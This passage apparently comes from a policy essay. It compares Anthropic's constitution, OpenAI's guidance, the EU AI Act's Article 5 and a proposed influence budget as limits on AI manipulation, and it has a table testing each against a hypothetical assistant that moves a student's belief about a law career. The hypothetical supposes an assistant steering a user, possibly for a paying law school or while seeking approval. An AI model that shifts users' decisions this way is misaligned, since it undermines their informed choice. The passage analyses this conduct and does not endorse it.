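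Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, is the final authority on how the company wants its Claude models to behave. It tells Claude not to exploit psychological weaknesses or create false impressions through selective framing. It also says that influence Claude would not be comfortable disclosing is a warning sign. Anthropic admits that training is difficult and that Claude may not always behave as intended.

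The European Union's AI Act sets a higher bar for calling something manipulation. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban protects people whose age, disability, or social or economic situation makes them vulnerable.

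The table shows how each requirement would apply to an assistant that moves the student from 0.5 to 0.6 with true statements.

| Requirement | What it restricts | Would it prevent the change? |
|---|---|---|
| No false statements | The signal | No |
| No steering with an agenda (OpenAI) | The sender's aim | Yes if the law school is paying, but perhaps not if the change is a by-product of seeking approval |
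| No false impressions through selective framing (Anthropic) | Signals and frames that distort beliefs | Only if she ends up with a false belief |
| No exploiting psychological weaknesses (Anthropic) | How the message works | Only if the talk exploits one |
| The EU's general ban on manipulation | Technique, effect and harm together | Probably not, unless the technique is manipulative and a law career seriously harms her |
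| A budget for influence (Kanwal and Tran) | Distance from a baseline | Yes, if the budget is small enough and the baseline leaves her at 0.5 |

Only the first requirement is purely a limit on signals, and a developer could test it without knowing anything about the student. The rule on false impressions comes close, since it concerns the beliefs a message produces. The EU's test depends on what she would otherwise have decided, so a court would need a baseline, as Kanwal and Tran do. It would also need a standard of harm independent of the weights the assistant gave her. A court could easily recognise debt or illness as harm whatever she came to value, but not a career in law.
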